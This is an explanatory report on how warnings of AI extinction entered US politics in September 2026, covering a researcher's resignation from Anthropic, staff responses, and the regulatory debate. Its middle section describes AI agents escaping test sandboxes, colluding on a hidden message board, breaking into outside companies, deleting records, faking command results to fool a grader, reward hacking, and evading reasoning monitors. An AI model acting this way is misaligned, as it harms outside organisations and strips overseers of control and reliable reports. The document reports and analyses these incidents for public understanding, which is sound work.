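# How warnings of AI extinction entered mainstream US debate in September 2026, and the push for regulation that followed

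## What was the warning, and why had US politics mostly ignored it?

In September 2026, the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction became a leading subject of US news and, within days, of US politics. The claim was decades old, but people who build AI systems revived it. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and publicly explained why. The heads of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, members of Congress called for binding rules, and President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

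*Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) appeared in the business magazine *Fortune* on 15 September. Kahn wrote that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them resigning and some still in their jobs, had accused the companies of recklessly risking human extinction. Their warnings had dominated the global news for an entire week, he wrote, and company heads and politicians had responded, after years in which US regulation and talks between governments had both mostly stalled. Kahn, who edits the magazine's AI coverage, was giving his impression of the news and had not counted stories, but others had the same impression. On 13 September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, for the news site Axios, that people were "panicked" about doom scenarios and that legislators had suddenly seen points to win by cracking down before the November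 midterm elections.

### The argument and its terms

Coxon wrote in posts that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*). Researchers call a danger of that size an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A large asteroid on course for Earth would pose the first kind of risk, and a regime of machines that kept people alive and comfortable but that nobody could ever vote out or switch off would pose the second.

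Coxon's charge concerned the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. All three increasingly sell their models as AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. An agent told to fix a faulty program will read the code, change it, run the tests and change it again if a test fails, without a person approving each step.

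Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. The best-known example that September dated from July, when OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. A system can be misaligned without malice. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had done its task by cheating.

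OpenAI could still shut those agents down. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. For example, developers would have lost control of an agent if copies of it ran on thousands of outside computers and restarted one another as fast as people found and deleted them.

The worst forms of the warning involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best scientists, programmers and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Many researchers expect companies to reach superintelligence, if at all, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. For example, a model might find a cheaper way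 to train models, engineers would use that method to train its successor, and the successor might then find a better method still. Part of this had already begun. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported Anthropic's mid-September statement that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work.

The argument is that once companies automate AI research, capability will grow faster and alignment methods will not keep up, so at some point a company will train a system that it can neither trust nor correct. If that system is a superintelligence with aims of its own, people may not survive its pursuit of those aims. Some of the companies' own senior staff accept the early steps of this argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said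 that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It did not use the word "extinction", and it asked only that the US government support work on tools for slowing down.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies build systems their own staff fear because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. His posts, written in a personal capacity, were reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He added that nobody yet knew how to align such systems dependably, and that existing techniques could only "nudge" them into behaving better. *Pacing the Frontier* also puts competition at the centre of the problem, saying that each company and each country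 is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On this account, a company's good intentions do not help much, so people who make the argument tend to ask for government action or a joint agreement.

### The warnings of 2023 and what came of them

Scientists and company heads had asked for action before. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter to all AI developers. Its signers, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop voluntarily. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI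 company, xAI, that July.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023. He had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and later won a Nobel Prize. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he left to speak freely about the risks. He was not promoting a bill or treaty, but he said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it.

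For a few weeks Washington seemed ready to act. At a Senate hearing in the middle of that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and senators of both parties supported a new federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems, but Congress never created it. ITIF's *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023) describes the agency as the most concrete idea from the hearing, and also mentions disagreements that were already visible despite the apparent consensus.

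At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It was easy for rivals to sign together because it committed them to nothing and included no call for a law, a pause or a deadline. By September, Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, Russell was complaining that the technology industry had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens".

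President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Fortune (2024) described it as a set of guidelines for about 50 federal agencies, under which companies would test their models for security risks and watermark AI-generated content. Critics said the order had no means of enforcement. In May 2024, a Senate working group on AI issued a report that, according to *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024), put off regulation and urged the government to spend billions on the technology. Two leading figures in OpenAI's safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that same month, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Lichtenberg thinks much of the public took the departures for an internal company quarrel because they followed the board's brief removal of Altman the previous November.

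The companies' position had also changed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a safety provision, which the institute considers minor, within fifteen months. Trump then repealed Biden's order, as Brookings notes. By July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, people who believed in speed had almost entirely displaced those who had shaped AI policy under Biden. They argued that if superintelligence was inevitable, the US had better get there before China. As a result, the researchers who feared extinction and the policy experts who worked on algorithmic fairness both lost their influence. The two groups had often disagreed about which dangers mattered most, though both wanted guardrails.

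### What the politicians argued about instead

When US politicians debated AI regulation in these years, Kahn writes, they talked about data centre construction and utility bills, jobs, education, mental health, algorithmic discrimination and civil liberties.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run, became the most heated of these subjects. Lichtenberg reports that three opinion trackers found the public shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the *Economist*/YouGov poll both put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or more, higher than opposition to nuclear power plants. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130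 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Over the summer Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both moved to pause or restrict construction, though they had earlier welcomed the industry.

Mental health entered the debate mostly as a concern about children. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, a column from late 2025, compares the campaign to protect children from chatbots' sometimes fatal advice to the 1990s campaign against tobacco companies. It also reports that every Democratic senator and all but one Republican had opposed a federal law that would have banned states from regulating AI, and that the proposal was back by late 2025. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, explained the vote by saying that people want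 AI but "want to be protected from abuse."

In education, the worry was that students would hand in a chatbot's work as their own. Concerns about discrimination and civil liberties included software that rejects job applicants unfairly and police use of facial recognition. On jobs, there was organised pressure from the right as well as the left. Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan is that technology should serve humans and not replace them, organised a letter in May 2026, just after technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI. Fortune (2026) reported the letter together with a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, in which 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures should be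 treated with some caution. Still, they suggest that many Republican voters would accept strict controls on AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Each of these subjects gave people something concrete to react to or act on, which the extinction warning did not. Households can see a higher power bill, a grieving parent can testify before a committee, and a governor can refuse a building permit. The extinction warning was a forecast about systems that nobody had yet built, often made by employees of the companies trying to build them. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about Hinton, whose warning in May 2023 had to persuade people by itself because there was no public backlash against AI for it to join. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they drew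 attention within their own community and then faded. He argues that the events of 2026 changed those conditions.

### From July to 16 September 2026

*Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), a Reuters chronology, starts the crisis on 3 September with an OpenAI product launch, though the incidents behind it go back to July. Accounts differ on the date of Coxon's resignation. Nolan puts it on Monday 7 September. Reuters puts it on Tuesday 8 September, as does the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates it to 9 September.

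- July: OpenAI agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 22 July: *Scientific American* covered OpenAI's admission, in Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.
- 28 July: Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures that day by the count of Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.
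- 26 August: OpenAI published its account of the incident, and outside investigators published theirs, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
- 28 August: OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which it had yet to release.
- 3 September: OpenAI launched Astra, its most capable public model, and acknowledged growing difficulty in monitoring its systems.
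- 8 September: OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which Fortune (2026) covered along with a dispute over credit.
- 8 September: Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
- 9 September: By that morning two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Marks and Evan Hubinger, had publicly backed parts of Coxon's account.
- 12 September: Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours.
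- 12 September: *Fortune* released an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.
- 15 September: *Fortune* reported that talk of existential risk had gone mainstream; by then Trump had rejected a slowdown.
- 16 September: OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six more attacks by their agents on outside systems.

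## Which incidents with AI agents raised fears of losing control?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a safety test. OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards they need. In this test it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a specific software weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards in its public products.

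Many of the exercises had no solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed among themselves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

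The agents had been getting around their isolation for two months before they attacked anyone outside OpenAI. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a message in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month, agents had used the same store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen signs of both. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the store. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests.

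On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise found a way to leave messages in the rebuilt store and asked for help. Within hours more than 50 others were using this message board, and together they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to check that they had used the permitted route, so they spent days trying to fool it.

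The agents were looking for clues on Hugging Face, where researchers keep data from such tests. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials for the site exposed online. The next day agents broke in from a hacked application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. By 13 July they had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to several clusters of machines.

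Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already sure their exercise had no answer.

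Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had reported the matter to the police but still did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests full of attack code, so the staff used an open model on their own machines.

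OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after its AI agents had spent nearly a week attacking its internal network and had gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only when it contacted that company about credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

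The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and some records of searches, but had not altered any public model or dataset. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI says some agents copied private test data to a public page, but it reports no effect on its own customers' data.

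"We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," Altman said in a statement carried by DW. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports his response and adds that a day earlier OpenAI had described another escape, in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who runs Schneier on Security, asked why OpenAI did not face charges under US computer-crime law, and thought that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In its August report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

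### What METR could and could not establish

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model that about 95% of the agents used, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

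About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR describes something close to an organisation. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Agents settled on shared words for pausing or vetoing an action. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agents also got in each other's way, and METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents had found no general way to fool the grader by 13 July, where METR's inquiry ended.

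Some agents gave up their chance of passing. Agents on the board could learn how grading worked only if some of them submitted early or crashed their own target programs. Recruiters looked for volunteers, often among agents with little computing budget left. One reluctant agent gave in after another argued that its own score was already worthless and that the result would help hundreds of others.

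The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged that this would be manipulating a person. In all the transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

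In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents faked command results. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents' reasoning suggests they were meant to deceive the automatic grader. Signs that they were meant to deceive people were rare and weak.

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, all of which matter for loss of control. METR also does not know why a large share of the agents, including every main coordinator of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though it suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Because these agents had stopped, the attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut it down, and nobody knows how far it would otherwise have gone.

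METR's method also had a weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5% of the attackers. They found that it made mistakes and uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. METR warns that the model may have made the agents look better behaved or better organised than they were.

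In its own inquiry, OpenAI focused on the causes. Its models earn rewards in training for completing tasks, and some had learned to earn them by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the test system became more common, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks the message boards grew out of other training that taught agents to work in teams.

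OpenAI also concluded that its existing tools could have prevented the break-in. It had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In later trials, adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

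The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's wishes, but people lost control of them only in the weak sense that, for weeks, those who could have stopped them did not understand what the agents were doing. Hugging Face locked the agents out once it noticed them, and OpenAI began ending their runs on the day of its alarm.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. As in ExploitGym, the models had to break into a target and retrieve a flag. In each test, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

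In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company of the same name. It recognised that the company was real but continued, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

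In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had been told that everything was simulated and had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The internal model's original decision to stop looked like luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now blames the models' habit of reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

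Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. The same caution applies to METR's finding in the Hugging Face case that the agents seldom wanted to deceive people, because METR relied largely on what the agents wrote.

Anthropic's cases were much smaller in scale, with seven runs of one agent each and no sign of agents working together. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get out, while Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open. The difference in harm was smaller. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records and Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 systems, whereas the only customer content that OpenAI's agents read at Hugging Face was five datasets. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

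Flawed training tasks may be a common cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of conduct, but it does not prove that cheating caused the real incidents. Anthropic says it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning.

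The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as its earlier four, but on 16 September Anthropic and OpenAI together disclosed six more attacks on outside systems.

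### AI doing AI research

The second source of alarm was the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and pointed to accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had each published. Anthropic's figure, that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, doesn't measure speed. If people must still choose the ideas and check the results, they can hold up the whole process however fast AI does the rest. The inquiries into the July incident offer some rough evidence, because investigating an incident, though different from designing a model, also depends on judgement. METR's investigators say they could not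 have got through the material in the time without AI, and Hugging Face did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. But METR also says its AI analysts made errors that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided, and often failed to pick out the most important findings.

There is better evidence that AI development was moving faster than the checks on it. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete. OpenAI said on 26 August that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tasks, was still on hold while it tested its safeguards. Even so, it began training a more powerful model two days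 later.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei argued that a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and that, given the pace of progress, such a swarm might exist within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). He worried that it could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm could grow if AI became more powerful without adequate guardrails. The forecast was part of his case for a three-step plan to pace development.

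The incident supports Amodei's starting point well. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, attacked companies nobody had told them to attack, and continued even after writing that they should not. But his description of them as a "fanatically devoted collective" goes further than METR's evidence. Many of the agents that sacrificed their runs had little left to lose, and some argued about it first. METR also had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and only 21 in helping their peers.

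The idea that such agents could form a persistent botnet is an extrapolation. The July agents were test runs on OpenAI's computers, and they lost access to Hugging Face when it revoked their credentials. To survive that response, a swarm would need to keep running, or leave working attack software behind, on machines its developer did not control. Leaving such software behind does not require very advanced AI. Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped in 1988 and spread to thousands of computers by itself. It would be far harder for agents to hold on to much of today's internet despite efforts by companies and governments to remove them, and nothing in July tested whether they could.

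Amodei also assumed that misalignment would stay about the same as capability grew. The evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but Anthropic doubts how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems and says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

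The date is the weakest part, because it depends on how fast capabilities will grow, and Amodei offered it as a worry without a calculation. It also depends on how well companies watch their agents. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in the kind of test that went wrong in July, and expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such monitoring can fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the internet it was attacking as a simulation.

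## Why did one researcher's resignation reach so many people?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI before he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He announced his resignation that evening in seven posts on X. The opening post was his first ever on the site, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. X counted more than 100 million views of it within about a day. It most likely spread so widely because Coxon made a frightening accusation in plain words, colleagues at Anthropic confirmed much of it within hours, and many people already distrusted AI companies. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed.

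### What Coxon posted

Coxon began by writing that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns by predicting text from an enormous collection. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he told CNN's Anderson Cooper the next night that the idea of using AI to make AI more intelligent scared him, rather than anything existing models could do.

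He then wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", in a passage that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length. Because this was a claim about other people's opinions, his colleagues could confirm or deny it.

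Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not accuse either company of faking it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that many OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He wrote in the thread that Anthropic's staff did understand, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

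He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. He told the *Journal* that staff at the companies had begun to talk of "crunch time" and the "endgame", and he thought events could slip out of effective human control by the end of 2027. In the thread he wrote that the endgame "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat software that many offices use. He suggested that preventing a race might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He said that he was leaving the industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he asked other staff to rethink their work.

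### His record at OpenAI and Anthropic

Critics soon questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy, replied that he was surprised by such a definitive conclusion after "six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, 2026). The technology blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), cites a *Daily Caller* report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean he worked there for ten weeks at most.

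Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. He said employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he left two months too early. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is the best source for how long he was there because it rests on an interview with him, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the detail about shares. If he was right, he joined in about May 2026 and had spent more than two and a half of his three years at OpenAI. His opening post names both companies together and doesn't show how uneven the split was.

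Coxon had spent three years at two leading companies, which gave him a reasonable basis for describing what AI researchers say to one another. But he had little basis for judging how Anthropic treats safety under pressure, because he had been there only four months and worked on pretraining, not safety. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that Anthropic staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

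He lost his Anthropic shares by leaving early, and he pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owns equity in OpenAI.

### What his colleagues said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon posted his claim about what AI developers believe. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

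Hubinger's forecast was milder than it first appeared. It extended to about 2036, while Coxon had written of the end of the 2020s. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

Other Anthropic staff supported Coxon over the following day. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reports. Samuel Marks said that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He also described the nearest thing to a plan, in which researchers hope to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current models.

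Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was not yet a viable scientific plan for the risks of recursively self-improving AI. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he and his colleagues were frightened and were not saying so as marketing. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. He said his job there had been to think about how to prevent that.

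Staff at OpenAI were more guarded. Jason Wolfe, a member of its technical staff, said he did not know what probability to give literal extinction. But he saw several ways AI could go badly, and thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid them all at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two OpenAI safety employees posted in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board on 9 September. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment, and said "most people could die" if that happened.

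These replies show that the fear was real and that people with senior safety jobs shared it, but not how common it was. Zeteo, which gathered many of them, was looking for researchers who had warned of the danger, and employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to reply. Among the staff who did reply, Wolfe came closest to dissent, by declining to give a number. Much of the sharpest criticism came from outside the companies.

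The companies said little officially. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but he did not accept Coxon's suggestion of a ban.

### How far the posts spread

About two-thirds of the post's first 169 million views came within roughly a day, and by the weekend it had nearly stopped spreading. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views on 9 September, the day after the resignation. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. The count was 167 million when Geudens (2026) reproduced the post in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*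 on 12 September, and 169 million the next day.

X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post on screen, even if they scroll past without reading it. The same person can add more views by seeing the post again, on the same device or another. Well under 169 million people therefore saw Coxon's post, and many of them were outside the United States. The counts are more useful for comparing posts.

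| Post on X | Views | When counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's opening post | 169 million | 13 September 2026 | paddo |
| Hubinger's reply | 40.2 million | 10 September 2026 | Zeteo |
| Coxon's post on what AI developers believe | 24.1 million | 10 September 2026 | Zeteo |
| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | 10 September 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Wang's post | 2.0 million | 10 September 2026 | Zeteo |
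| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours after posting | Lichtenberg |

Reposts are a stricter measure than views, because a user has to decide to pass the post on. Coxon's opening post had 164,000 reposts by 13 September, and Sharma's had about 5,000 after two days. Coxon's lead was therefore about 33 to 1 in reposts, compared with about 169 to 1 in views. Her post had three more days to collect reposts, so the true gap was probably somewhat smaller, though still large.

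Attention also spread beyond X. Coxon was on CNN on 9 September, and the same day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. PBS, the US public broadcaster, ran an Associated Press story about the resignation on its website. By 10 September, as Forlini reported, the country singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. The next day, the celebrity-news site TMZ published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026). In *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), published in *Time* a week after the resignation, Perrigo credited it with drawing public attention to AI safety.

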